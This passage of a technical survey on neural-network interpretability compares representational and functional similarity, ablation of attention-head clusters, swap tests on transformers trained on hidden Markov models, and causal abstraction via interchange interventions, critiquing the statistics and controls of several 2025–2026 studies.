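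In practice, a later layer may be unable to use information that is present in principle. Almudévar and Ortega therefore limit the comparison to a chosen family of functions, such as rotations or arbitrary linear maps, and count only the information that these can extract. This is the "usable" information of the title. A larger family can only make two representations more similar. No rotation turns the hidden vectors of A into those of B, because the angle between them differs, but a linear map does. The verdicts on the three small networks are as follows, with linear maps as the allowed family:

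| | Braun and colleagues | Almudévar and Ortega |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | same function, different representations | similar in both senses |
| A and C | different functions, same representation | similar in both senses |

The results don't conflict, because the papers use "function" differently. Braun and colleagues mean what the network actually outputs, while Almudévar and Ortega mean what the best possible readout could get from the representation, and they state that the networks' own outputs need not agree. A and C contain the same information, so either could replace the other if given a new readout. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to reuse a layer, but an interpreter who wants to know what the network does with the layer also needs the readout.

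Their definition of functional similarity is closely related to predictive equivalence. If neither representation adds anything about *Y* beyond what the other provides, both must give the same probabilities for *Y* on every input. Grouping inputs by those probabilities therefore gives the same groups with either representation. This also explains why, as they also find, two representations that are functionally similar for a detailed task are similar for any coarser version of it. Merging answers can't create a difference between identical predictions.

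To measure functional similarity, Almudévar and Ortega use model stitching. They train a small layer, the stitcher, to translate one network's representation into another's, and the second network's remaining layers then compute the output. They state that two representations are functionally similar exactly when perfect stitchers exist in both directions. One half of this equivalence fails, because perfect stitchers can exist in both directions between representations that are not functionally similar. Suppose the task is to report a coin toss, and each representation holds a copy of the result with its own independent 10% chance of error. Either copy can replace the other with no loss of average performance, so the stitching is perfect both ways. But the copies disagree on 18% of inputs, and the second adds about 0.21 bits of information about the toss to what the first provides. Successful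 stitching shows that two representations are equally good for a task, which is weaker than showing that they lead to the same predictions.

Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers and counted a pair as functionally similar if stitching kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the share of functionally similar pairs approached 100%. Many pairs with low representational similarity also met this threshold, as the theory allows, but some of these may be equally accurate without making the same predictions. On a dataset with 100 classes in 20 broader categories, similarity for the broad categories was almost always at least as high as for the classes. The study included no transformers and compared only networks of the same general type.

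Neither this work nor that of Braun and colleagues justifies merging two similar states within one network, as similarity-based grouping does. The theorem of Almudévar and Ortega compares whole representations across all inputs. For two individual states, similarity implies nearly equal outputs only if small changes in the activations cause small enough changes in the output. If an output probability never changes by more than twice the distance that the activations move, two states at a distance of 0.01 differ by at most 0.02 in that probability. Near a sharp threshold, no useful bound of this kind exists. Cosine similarity doesn't provide one either, because it ignores length. In the two-neuron network, the gradients for the inputs 3 and 4 have a cosine of 1, but the outputs are 6 and 8.

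### Measures of similarity disagree

An interpreter who settles on representational similarity still has to choose a measure, and the choice makes a large difference. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, applied seven common measures to 35 image models. All the models had learned from the same collection of images, but they came from families with different architectures and training methods. Wu and colleagues asked how clearly each measure separated the families. Their main score, *d*′, is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the values:

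| Measure | What it compares | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | distances between inputs | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | inner products between inputs | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | neurons, after pairing them up | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | activations, after the best rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | activations, after the best linear map | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | shared linear directions, weighted by importance | 1.55 |
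| SVCCA | shared linear directions among the strongest ones | 1.02 |

The pattern fits the theory of usable information. Among the measures that map one network's activations onto another's, those that allow more flexible maps rate networks as more similar, so they separate the families less. The measures also group the networks differently. RSA roughly separated convolutional networks, an older design for images, from transformers, while the two CCA measures at the bottom of the table gave no stable clusters.

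Almudévar and Ortega found closer agreement within a narrower set. In simple networks without convolutions, their score based on rotations and rescaling accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% in RSA, but only 65% in SVCCA. Measures tend to agree when they ignore the same differences between representations, but not otherwise.

Wu and colleagues then combined all seven measures, strengthening the links between models that several measures supported. The combined score separated the families far better than any single measure, with a *d*′ of 12.42. It also grouped together self-supervised models, which learn without labels, even when their architectures differed. Agreement between measures may therefore be more informative than any single measure, at least about how a model was made.

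A high score on this test does not establish that a measure reveals what a model computes, because the test scores measures on how well they tell model families apart. If two families had learned the same computation in different ways, a measure that correctly rated them as similar would score lower.

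## Whether trained networks use the groups that are found

A clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not the network uses them. To find out if it does, an experimenter has to change something inside the network and observe the output. Two studies from 2026 did this after grouping by similarity, one with attention heads (components) and one with activation vectors (states).

### Removing groups of attention heads

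In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads by co-activation. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu measured each head's focus as the largest share of attention it gave to any one token. A head counted as "on" for the half of the inputs on which it was most focused. Xu then predicted each head's on-off pattern from those of all the other heads, and clustered the heads by the strength of these dependencies.

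Xu then ran an ablation test on one cluster from each clustering, setting the outputs of its heads to zero and measuring the loss, the accuracy and the logit of the correct token (the raw score that the model turns into a probability). Five random groups of the same size served as controls. A cluster passed if removing it raised the loss and lowered the accuracy and the logit, and if at least one of these effects was clearly larger than when the random groups were removed.

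Xu ran the test on OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, two language models with about a billion weights each. The synthetic inputs contained repeated patterns for the model to continue, and the others were natural text. All four clusters passed:

| Model and inputs | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss, random groups | Correct token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 2.56 → 0.99 |
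| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 1.81 → 1.17 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 11.44 → 6.56 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 12.19 → 9.19 |

The most convincing result comes from OLMo on natural text. Removing ten heads from its first two layers cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while every random removal slightly lowered the loss. The effect on the loss is 36 standard deviations from the controls, but Xu warns against reading too much into this number, which is large mainly because the controls barely differed from one another.

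Removing the five-head group in OLMo clearly affects the model's output, but it can hardly show that these heads continue patterns, because the intact model was barely continuing patterns itself. All five heads are in the first layer, and removing them raised the loss slightly more than removing all 16 heads of that layer (1.85 against 1.78). Xu concludes that the five account for nearly all of the layer's contribution to this task. But the intact model got only 20 of the 2,000 synthetic examples right, and its loss was 9.47, when guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give about 10.8. Without the five heads, the model got 5 examples right and its loss was 11.33, which is worse than guessing.

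Each test also used only five random groups as controls. The chosen group raised the loss more than all five in every test, but a sixth random group would do that one time in six. The increase in loss for the five-head group was 1.83 standard deviations above the mean for its controls. With so few controls, a random group would land that far above the mean about 9% of the time, if the damage follows a normal distribution. The controls for the 25-head group came from the 31 other heads in the same seven layers, so any two control groups shared at least 19 heads. For natural text, Xu's general protocol draws the controls from the whole model, although the chosen groups came from the first few layers, so part of the difference between chosen and random groups may only reflect that early layers matter more than late ones.

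Pythia's result on natural text depends on the choice of measure. For a single prediction with logits *z*ⱼ, the loss is

$$\log\sum_j e^{z_j}-z_{\text{correct}}.$$

Removing the nine heads lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 on average but raised the loss by only 0.05, so the first term of the loss must have fallen by 2.95. The leading tokens as a whole lost nearly as much as the correct one, so the probabilities changed little. Xu suggests that later layers partly make up for the missing heads, and recommends the logit as the main measure. That recommendation seems mistaken, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change a model's predictions. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the nine heads matter.

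Xu clustered the heads without using labels, but used labels to choose what to test. Xu already had labels for many heads, such as "attends to the previous token", from the work behind *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), an earlier recipe for finding circuits by ranking heads and then ablating them. Xu picked the number of clusters that agreed best with these labels, and then favoured clusters whose labelled heads were of one type. The four passes therefore show that a cluster chosen with this help can matter to the model, but not how often clusters do, which would have required ablating all of them. The clusters also depended heavily on the inputs. Clusterings of the same model on synthetic and natural text agreed by at most 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance.

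A more basic limit of ablation is that a group of heads can pass the test even if the heads do not work together. If removing any one of five unrelated heads raised the loss by 0.37, removing all five could raise it by 1.85. Comparing the increase in loss from removing the whole group with the sum of the increases from removing each head alone would help to distinguish such a collection from a circuit.

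### A group that the model does better without

The test failed in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 separate blocks of neurons, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model uses about one billion of its seven billion weights for each token. On natural text, clusters of OLMoE's heads matched the known labels no better than chance, with a score of 0.006.

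Xu suspected that the routing changes which heads work together. To test this, Xu divided the 2,000 inputs into four sets by their routing patterns and clustered the heads separately in each. In the largest set, with 637 inputs, the match with the labels rose to 0.191. Dividing the inputs at random gave a best match of 0.085 on average over ten attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.035. The routing result is 3.05 standard deviations above that average, so it probably did not arise just from dividing the data.

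Removing a group of 22 heads from this clustering improved the predictions. The loss fell by 0.65 on the 637 inputs and by 1.25 on the rest, compared with 0.08 and 0.20 for random groups. Statistical evidence for a clustering therefore doesn't guarantee that the model relies on a group taken from it.

Even so, the signal was not strong evidence for this particular group, because it measured how well the whole clustering matched the labels, and only two of the 22 heads had a label. The measures also conflict. On the 637 inputs, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52, which Xu counts as a change in the wrong direction, although a falling logit is damage by the study's own criteria. Random removals lowered the average loss on natural text in all three models, which suggests that the models were often confidently wrong at the positions tested. If so, any disturbance that made them less confident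 would have lowered the loss. The group still fails, because removing it did not raise the loss and did not raise the number of errors by more than random removals did. But the failure may be due as much to this batch of text as to mixture-of-experts models, and Xu makes no general claim about them from one example.

Xu also applied the test to models at earlier stages of training, this time grouping heads by where they attend. In the finished OLMo, some heads attend mainly to the first token. After two billion tokens of training, these heads showed almost no such preference (they scored 0.6, and the label requires 30), but removing them already reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads. In Pythia after one billion tokens, the previous-token heads had a very clear pattern, scoring 74, but the model predicted no worse without them. A shared attention pattern can therefore appear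 well before or well after the heads become important.

### Clusters of activations as hidden states

The results of ablating a language model can't be checked against a known right answer. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols. Every version of the model had the same transition probabilities between states, and only how reliably the symbols indicated the state varied. For example, one state produced its most likely symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium version and 24% in the hard version. X trained five networks on each version until their loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible.

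X then clustered the activation vectors by proximity into four groups, and used labelled sequences to match each group to a hidden state. On new sequences, X counted how often each cluster followed each other cluster. If the clusters behave like the hidden states, these frequencies *T̂* should be close to the true transition probabilities *T*. The error is

$$\frac14\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\log\frac{T_{ij}}{\hat T_{ij}},$$

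which is zero for a perfect match. The controls were untrained networks with the same architecture and the trained networks' own clusters in shuffled order:

| Version | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the trained networks' clusters scored clearly better than the shuffled clusters, but only about 0.006 better than the untrained networks' clusters, which is well within the variation between runs. The activations of a network with random weights still carry information about recent symbols. When each state has its own most common symbol, sorting by recent symbols is nearly the same as sorting by state. The clusters therefore reflect real structure in the data, but they are not evidence that the network learned it. Lin's kernel spectra had the same problem,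 since one of the two gaps was there before training.

In the medium version, where a single symbol is a poorer clue, training did help. The trained networks beat the untrained ones in all five runs, by 0.049 on average. The effect is real but modest, because the untrained networks already achieved more than 60% of the improvement over shuffled clusters. Longer training might have produced a larger difference, since with 1,200 sequences, batches of 256 and at most 30 passes through the data, no network received more than about 150 updates.

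Being able to read a belief state out of a network is weak evidence that training put it there. A linear readout from the trained activations recovered the ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state well, accounting for 92.5% of their variation in the easy version. But readouts from the untrained networks were almost as accurate, and readouts from the last four symbols alone were slightly better. Jerpelea's comparison network, whose training text lacked only the ring, is a stricter control than an untrained network.

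The collapse in the hard version is limited evidence about how the networks represent the hidden states. The ideal observer named the hidden state correctly only 38% of the time, compared with about 37% for always naming the most common state. Under the model's probabilities, knowing the hidden state exactly would improve prediction of the next symbol by only about 0.019 nats over knowing just how common each symbol is. A network that ignored its input could therefore have met the 0.02-nat target. X suggests that the hard networks may have a smooth representation without four separate regions, but they may instead have learned almost nothing about the sequence.

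X also checked whether the clusters form a Markov chain. In the easy version, knowing the previous cluster reduced uncertainty about the next by 0.104 nats, and also knowing the one before that reduced it by another 0.011. The second reduction would be zero for an exact Markov chain, so the clusters are approximately lumpable. The reductions were 0.032 and 0.005 in the medium version and essentially zero in the hard version. A second set of transition probabilities gave the same decline from easy to hard.

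### Swapping and forcing states

If two activation vectors belong to the same state, exchanging them should not change the network's predictions. X replaced the vector at one position with a vector from another sequence, taken either from the same cluster or from a different one, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. This swap uses only vectors that the network produces. In a second test, called state forcing, X inserted the average vector of a cluster and measured how far the output was from the symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state. As a control, X inserted the average vector of a wrong cluster.

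| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap within a cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Swap between clusters | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Forcing: original vector | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| Forcing: correct average | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Forcing: wrong average | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

In the easy version, a swap between clusters changed the prediction 27 times as much as a swap within one. The difference between the two effects was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium version and 0.002 in the hard version. Forcing the correct state more than halved the error in the easy and medium versions, and forcing a wrong state increased it. In the hard version, it made almost no difference which average X inserted.

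X made these interventions at resid_post_1, which by the usual numbering from zero is the output of the second and last layer. Only the final readout comes after it, so replacing the vector replaces the whole prediction at that position. The swap test therefore checks whether two histories in the same cluster give similar probabilities for the next symbol. This tests predictive equivalence directly, but only one symbol ahead. It can't show that the network moves from state to state, because later positions never read the last layer's output. Any clustering by proximity should also produce some of the contrast between swaps within and across clusters, because a smooth readout gives similar outputs for nearby vectors. Comparing the two kinds of swap using vectors that are equally far apart would remove this effect.

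Both studies use similarity to find candidate groups and a second test to decide which to keep. One study ablates groups of heads, which shows whether the model needs a group but not whether its heads are interchangeable. The other tests interchangeability directly by swapping members of a cluster, but this gives little evidence about whether training created the cluster. Support for a group would be much stronger than in either study if ablation showed that the model needs the group, and the states of its components also passed a swap test that an untrained network failed.

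### Starting from the predictive classes

The converse experiment would fix the predictive classes first and then look for the components that correspond to them. An experimenter could choose a source with known causal states, sort histories by state, and look for neurons or heads that respond to the state regardless of which history led to it. Exchanging only these components' activations between two histories in the same state should leave the predictions unchanged, while exchanging them between histories in different states should exchange the predictions too. Random components and an untrained network would again serve as controls. The experimenter would then check whether the components have similar gradients, and so whether grouping by similarity would also have found them. No study appears to have done all of this, but several have done parts of it.

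Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, come closest. They trained transformers to multiply a list of elements from a mathematical group with 60 members, writing down the running product after each step. The running product is all one needs to remember about the elements already used, so it serves as a causal state. Zhang and colleagues sorted the prompts by the product they lead to and looked for neurons active for one product but not for others. They could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer to a state, 79.6% in the layer before it and 38.7% in the layer before that. Two prompts activated almost the same neurons if they had the same product, and almost entirely different ones if they did not.

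They also replaced activations with those from prompts that had a different answer. This had a large effect in the late neuron layers and very little in the attention heads. But they replaced whole layers, not the neurons of a single state. Also, each state has its own token, which the network must write next, so a neuron that appears to belong to a state may simply promote that token. The mechanism did not extend far beyond the training data either. A version of the network trained on up to 20 elements was right 99% of the time at 20 elements, 24% at 24 and never at 30.

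Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, used the predictive structure to work out what a transformer's components should look like. Their data came from a three-state hidden Markov model that moves to each of the other two states with probability *x*. The influence of an old symbol on the correct belief shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3*x* per step. If attention does the updating, a head's attention to a token should shrink by the same factor for each step further back the token is. For *x* = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and attention in a trained one-layer transformer closely followed this pattern.

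The theory also predicts when a network needs more than one head. If *x* is above one third, the factor is negative (−0.2 for *x* = 0.4), so the influence of a symbol alternates between positive and negative. One head can't reproduce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did predict worse in this case, and when Piotrowski and colleagues added a second head, the two heads divided the positive and negative parts between them. The heads belong together because of what they jointly compute, even though their contributions point in opposite directions. The result covers only small networks and one family of sources, but in this case an analyst could predict the components from the predictive structure alone.

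Other researchers have specified the belief states first and then looked for matching directions in the activations. These directions also need a causal test, as *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows with one of Shai and colleagues' small transformers. The paper compares a linear readout fitted by ordinary regression with one fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Ordinary regression recovered the beliefs about 40 times more accurately. But shifting the activations along its directions hardly changed the output, and the error relative to the correct new prediction was 0.214. Shifting them along the ridge directions gave an error of 0.002.

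The reason lies in the weight that regression gives to a direction in which the activations have variance σ². If its covariance with the target is *c*, and *n* is the number of examples, the weight is

$$w=\frac{c}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n},$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty and is zero in ordinary regression. A nearly constant direction with *c* = 0.0001 and σ² = 0.000001 gets a weight of 100, although it may have no effect on the output. A penalty of λ/*n* = 0.01 reduces this to 0.01, but hardly changes the weight of about 0.5 for a direction with *c* = 1 and σ² = 2. Emneby and colleagues still needed interventions to choose λ. They found the same contrast for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, a much larger language model.

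A layer can also contain usable information that the network no longer needs. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave pre-trained language models sequences from hidden Markov models. They could read quantities useful for the prediction from the earlier layers, but the later layers bypassed these quantities.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) report a case in which similarity and behaviour agree. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations and output probabilities over all questions with the same answer. The averages for the seven days form a loop in both the activations and the outputs, and distances along the two loops have a correlation of 0.99. Moving the activations along their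 loop shifted the output through the days in order, while moving them in a straight line between two days made the output jump. Conversely, when they searched for activation changes that would move the output smoothly, they recovered the curve of the activation loop. However, they assumed the classes rather than finding them, since they averaged over answers, and they looked for a shape in the activations, not for the components that produce it.

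In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, Park and Choi (2026) group inputs by equivalent behaviour on a chosen task and propose that a model handles each group with a shared internal state. In their experiments, models that had learned a broad rule often failed to revise it for one subgroup without disturbing the rest. This would be expected if the models used shared states, but the evidence is only behavioural, and Park and Choi leave the search for the states to later work.

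The most direct test of whether a network merges equivalent states comes from Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*. The task takes four numbers from 0 to 15 and computes

$$z_2=(a+b+c)\bmod 16,\qquad z_3=(5z_2+d)\bmod 16,\qquad y=z_3\bmod 8.$$

Adding 8 to *z*₂ never changes the answer *y*. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), *z*₂ is 4, *z*₃ is 5 and the answer is 5. Replacing 4 with 12 changes *z*₃ to 13, but the answer is still 5. The values 4 and 12 are therefore equivalent for predicting only the answer.

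Belay trained three transformers on the answers alone, and all three got every test example right. In one of them, Belay used linear probes to try to read *z*₂ from the activations at 20 places. The best probe identified *z*₂ correctly 23.8% of the time, and the best probe for *z*₂ mod 8, the part that matters for the answer, was right 45.5% of the time. The best probe for telling apart equivalent values, such as 4 and 12, was right 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. The 23.8% is also about what one would get by taking the best probe's value for *z*₂ mod 8 and guessing between the two candidates.

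One would expect this pattern from a network that keeps only the distinctions that matter for its output. However, none of the 20 places met Belay's preset standard of 90% for *z*₂ mod 8, so Belay ran no causal test and did not examine the other two networks. The network may never compute *z*₂, because the answer equals (5(*a* + *b* + *c*) + *d*) mod 8, which can be worked out in other ways. Linear probes could also have missed a more complicated encoding.

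Belay's main experiment shows that networks can also represent equivalent states differently. Belay built other networks that had to compute *z*₂ and *z*₃ on the way to the answer, and trained them to get both values right. When Belay replaced *z*₂ with the equivalent value in these networks, *z*₃ changed as predicted and the answer stayed the same. The original and replacement values of *z*₂ are therefore equivalent for predicting the answer, but not for predicting *z*₃, the network's next internal state.

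## What each grouping entitles an interpreter to claim

An interpreter of Belay's networks could correctly report that swapping 4 and 12 does not affect the answer, but would go too far in saying that the networks do not distinguish between them. More generally, some groupings support only a description of the data, while others come closer to explaining how the network works.

### Five claims in order of strength

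| Claim | Grouping that supports it | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| These items vary together on this data. | Similar activations | New data, and an untrained network for comparison |
| A small weight change that affects the output on one input also affects it on the other. | Similar gradients | None for small changes; a trial of the actual change for large ones |
| Swapping these states leaves a specified future unchanged. | Predictive equivalence | Swaps inside the network, at a point that the later computation reads |
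| These components implement this step. | Neither on its own | Ablation of the components, and swaps that show they carry the step's result |
| The network runs this algorithm. | Neither on its own | Interventions on every variable of the algorithm, a limit on how freely the analyst may match the two, and new inputs |

The claims are ordered by how much information they give about how the network works, but a later claim does not always imply an earlier one. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the third claim holds for the inputs 3 and −2, because swapping their activations, (6, 0) and (0, 2), leaves the output at 6. The second claim does not hold for them, because their gradients do not overlap. For the inputs 3 and 4, the second claim holds but the third does not.

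### What gradients leave open

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it can mispredict the effect of ablation, which is a large one. On the input 3, the two-neuron network multiplies the input by the first neuron's weights, 2 and 1, to get 6. The gradients for these weights are 3 and 6. If the gradients stayed constant as both weights fell to zero, the output would change by −2 × 3 − 1 × 6 = −12. The actual change is −6. The prediction counts the same loss twice because each gradient is calculated with the other weight held fixed.

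A gradient of zero can be misleading too. The second neuron is off for the input 3, so its weights have zero gradient there. But changing its first weight from −1 to 1 would turn it on and raise the output by 9.

Gradient similarity is also partly correlational. Two weights with a large entry in *J*ᵀ*J* may belong to one mechanism, or to two unrelated mechanisms that the network happens to use on every input in the sample. A more varied sample could separate the two mechanisms, but the analyst cannot tell from the matrix that the sample was too narrow.

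A defender can reply that the gradient is causal, not correlational, because it measures how the network's output would change if someone changed a weight slightly. Some questions are also about small changes. For example, the eNTK contains the information needed to predict which other answers will shift when a model trains a little more on one example, whereas a large ablation would predict this poorly.

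The defender can recover the ablation's effect by averaging the gradient along the path to it. As the two weights shrink together from (2, 1) to (0, 0), their gradients fall steadily from (3, 6) to zero, so the averages are 1.5 and 3. The predicted change is therefore −2 × 1.5 − 1 × 3 = −6, which is correct. However, the objection still holds for gradients taken only from the trained network. Averaging requires the gradients of many altered networks, and running the ablation would be easier.

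### What predictions leave open

Grouping by predictive equivalence doesn't show how a machine makes its predictions, because two machines can make the same predictions in different ways. For example, one program for predicting a source that prints its 1s in pairs stores a single bit, which it flips after every 1. Another stores a table with the right prediction for each of the 46,365 strings of one to 20 symbols that the source can print from a fresh start. Both programs sort these strings into the same two causal states, but only the first has a part that tracks whether a pair is unfinished. The second also stops working once the source has printed a 21st symbol, while the first continues to work.

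Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. Causal states defined by outputs guarantee only behavioural faithfulness.

One reply from supporters of predictive equivalence is that causal states still limit what the mechanism can be. Every optimal predictor of this source must keep enough information to tell an open pair from a complete one, whether it uses a bit or a table. An interpreter who knows the causal states therefore knows which distinction to look for before examining the network's internals. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) mentions similar results, in which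 good enough behaviour guarantees that a matching structure exists somewhere inside the agent. The results don't show where the structure is or what form it takes.

The other reply is to count the network's own later states as part of the future. The bit and the table are then different, because their internal states differ even when their predictions agree. But if the future includes every internal detail, there may be nothing left to merge. The interpreter then has to decide which internal details matter, which the grouping was supposed to help with.

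### When a grouping becomes mechanistic

A third position is that neither grouping describes a mechanism until interventions confirm it. This fits the narrowest of the four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" that Saphra and Wiegreffe identify. That meaning excludes methods that compare inputs and outputs without examining what happens between them, such as building predictive classes from behaviour. It also excludes methods that describe the structure of representations without a causal test, such as clustering activations.

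Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, even the induction circuit is only part of an explanation. An interpreter would also have to explain how the model recognises that the text repeats and how it turns the token it finds into a prediction.

A mechanistic explanation need not include every detail. Philosophers of science use "mechanistic" for explanations of what a system does in terms of its parts, their activities and their organisation. Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, argue that such explanations are abstract by nature, and that even an ideally complete one would leave out detail. Besides shortening an explanation, some kinds of abstraction identify the particular components, the subset of their causal powers and the relations between them that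 produce a suitably general phenomenon.

On this view, a coarse-grained description of a network can still explain it mechanistically, but only if it keeps the parts and relations that produce the behaviour. A list of causal states doesn't identify any parts, and a cluster of weights with similar gradients identifies parts but not how they interact.

### A worked example of causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction makes "interventions confirm it" precise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of network variables, along with a map that translates their values into values of the algorithm's variable. The sets cannot overlap, and they need not include every network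 variable.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and translating can happen in either order:

$$\tau(\text{run } L \text{ after } i)=\text{run } H \text{ after } \omega(i).$$

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is an intervention on the network, ω(*i*) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the values of the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables. Jenner's consistency test has the same form but compares steps of a computation instead of interventions on it.

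For a small example, take a task that psychologists have used to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that both match or both differ. If the objects are the numbers 0 and 1, an obvious algorithm has three steps:

- *B*₁ is 1 if *x*₁ = *x*₂, and otherwise 0.
- *B*₂ is 1 if *x*₃ = *x*₄, and otherwise 0.
- The answer is "same" if *B*₁ = *B*₂, and otherwise "different".

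The following network, a simplified version of one by Geiger, Harding and Icard, also solves the task. Its output *y* is 0 for "same" and 1 for "different".

$$\begin{aligned}h_1&=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\\ h_3&=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3),\\ k_1&=\max(0,\,h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4),\\ k_2&=\max(0,\,h_3+h_4-h_1-h_2),\\ y&=k_1+k_2.\end{aligned}$$

The proposed alignment matches *B*₁ with the neurons *h*₁ and *h*₂ and sets *B*₁ to 1 when they are equal. It matches *B*₂ with *h*₃ and *h*₄ in the same way. It leaves the neurons *k*₁ and *k*₂ unmatched.

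To test an alignment, an analyst uses interchange interventions. The network runs on a base input while some of its neurons take the values they would have on a source input:

| | Input | (*h*₁, *h*₂) | (*h*₃, *h*₄) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Source | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Base with (*h*₁, *h*₂) from the source | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

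Both inputs on their own give "different", but the mixture gives "same". The algorithm behaves the same way. On the base input, *B*₁ is 1 and *B*₂ is 0, so setting *B*₁ to its source value of 0 makes the two equal. The network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues checked a larger handcrafted network, with three shapes as the possible objects, on all interventions of this kind, including more than half a million that replace both intermediate values.

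A second network gives the same answers but computes them differently. It has two intermediate values: *D*₁, which is the same as *B*₁, and *D*₂, which is the final answer (1 for "same"). The output copies *D*₂, so replacing *D*₁ with its value from the source does not change the output, although the algorithm's answer would change. The two networks are equivalent for predicting the output, but this intervention distinguishes them.

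When the network and the algorithm agree only partly, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the two give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, this measures only ordinary agreement between outputs, so the extra information comes from mixing different inputs.

Geiger and colleagues also prove that every alignment breaks down into three operations. The first drops some variables, here *k*₁ and *k*₂. The second groups components by merging variables, as when *h*₁ and *h*₂ together become *B*₁. The third groups states by merging values, as when the activations (0, 1) and (1, 0) both become *B*₁ = 0.

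Each grouping can propose one of these mergers in the example. The activations (0, 1) and (1, 0) are predictively equivalent, because they give the same output for any values of *h*₃ and *h*₄. Gradients suggest how to merge the neurons. The weights of *h*₁ and those of *h*₂ never have a gradient on the same input, so comparing them directly gives a similarity of 0. But both have a cosine of 0.71 with the weight from *k*₁ to the output. A walker on the weights can therefore get from *h*₁ to *h*₂, but never to *h*₃ or *h*₄. (This takes the slope of max(0, *z*) at zero to be 0, as software usually does.)

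The spectrum is less decisive. The walk's eigenvalues are 1, 1, 0.74 and 0.74, followed by zeros. The two eigenvalues of 1 correspond to the two isolated sets, which match *B*₁ and *B*₂. The largest drop comes after the fourth eigenvalue, which suggests a separate group for each of the four first-layer neurons. This finer grouping also fits the network, under an algorithm that determines which number in each pair is larger. Interventions can show that both descriptions are faithful, but the choice between them depends on how much detail the interpreter wants.

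### Can any network match any algorithm?

Trained networks seldom keep their variables in separate neurons. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, earlier work on the task with two pairs found no match for the algorithm in a trained network when each variable had to be a set of neurons, but did find one after rotating a layer's activations into new coordinates. This technique, called distributed alignment search, trains the rotation so that swapping some of the new coordinates changes the output as the algorithm requires.

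A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible relabelling of a layer's activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not restrict which maps an analyst may use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves that task, given four assumptions. The possible inputs are countable, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can still produce every output, and the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

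The proof works roughly as follows. Every input produces a distinct activation vector in each layer, so an analyst can choose a map that recovers the input from that vector and writes the algorithm's values into any coordinates. When an intervention mixes coordinates from two inputs, the map can turn the mixture into an activation vector that gives the required output.

The second network above shows how this can happen. It failed the test for *B*₁, but an analyst can relabel its values (*D*₁, *D*₂) as

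$$B_1=D_1,\qquad B_2=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }D_1=D_2\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

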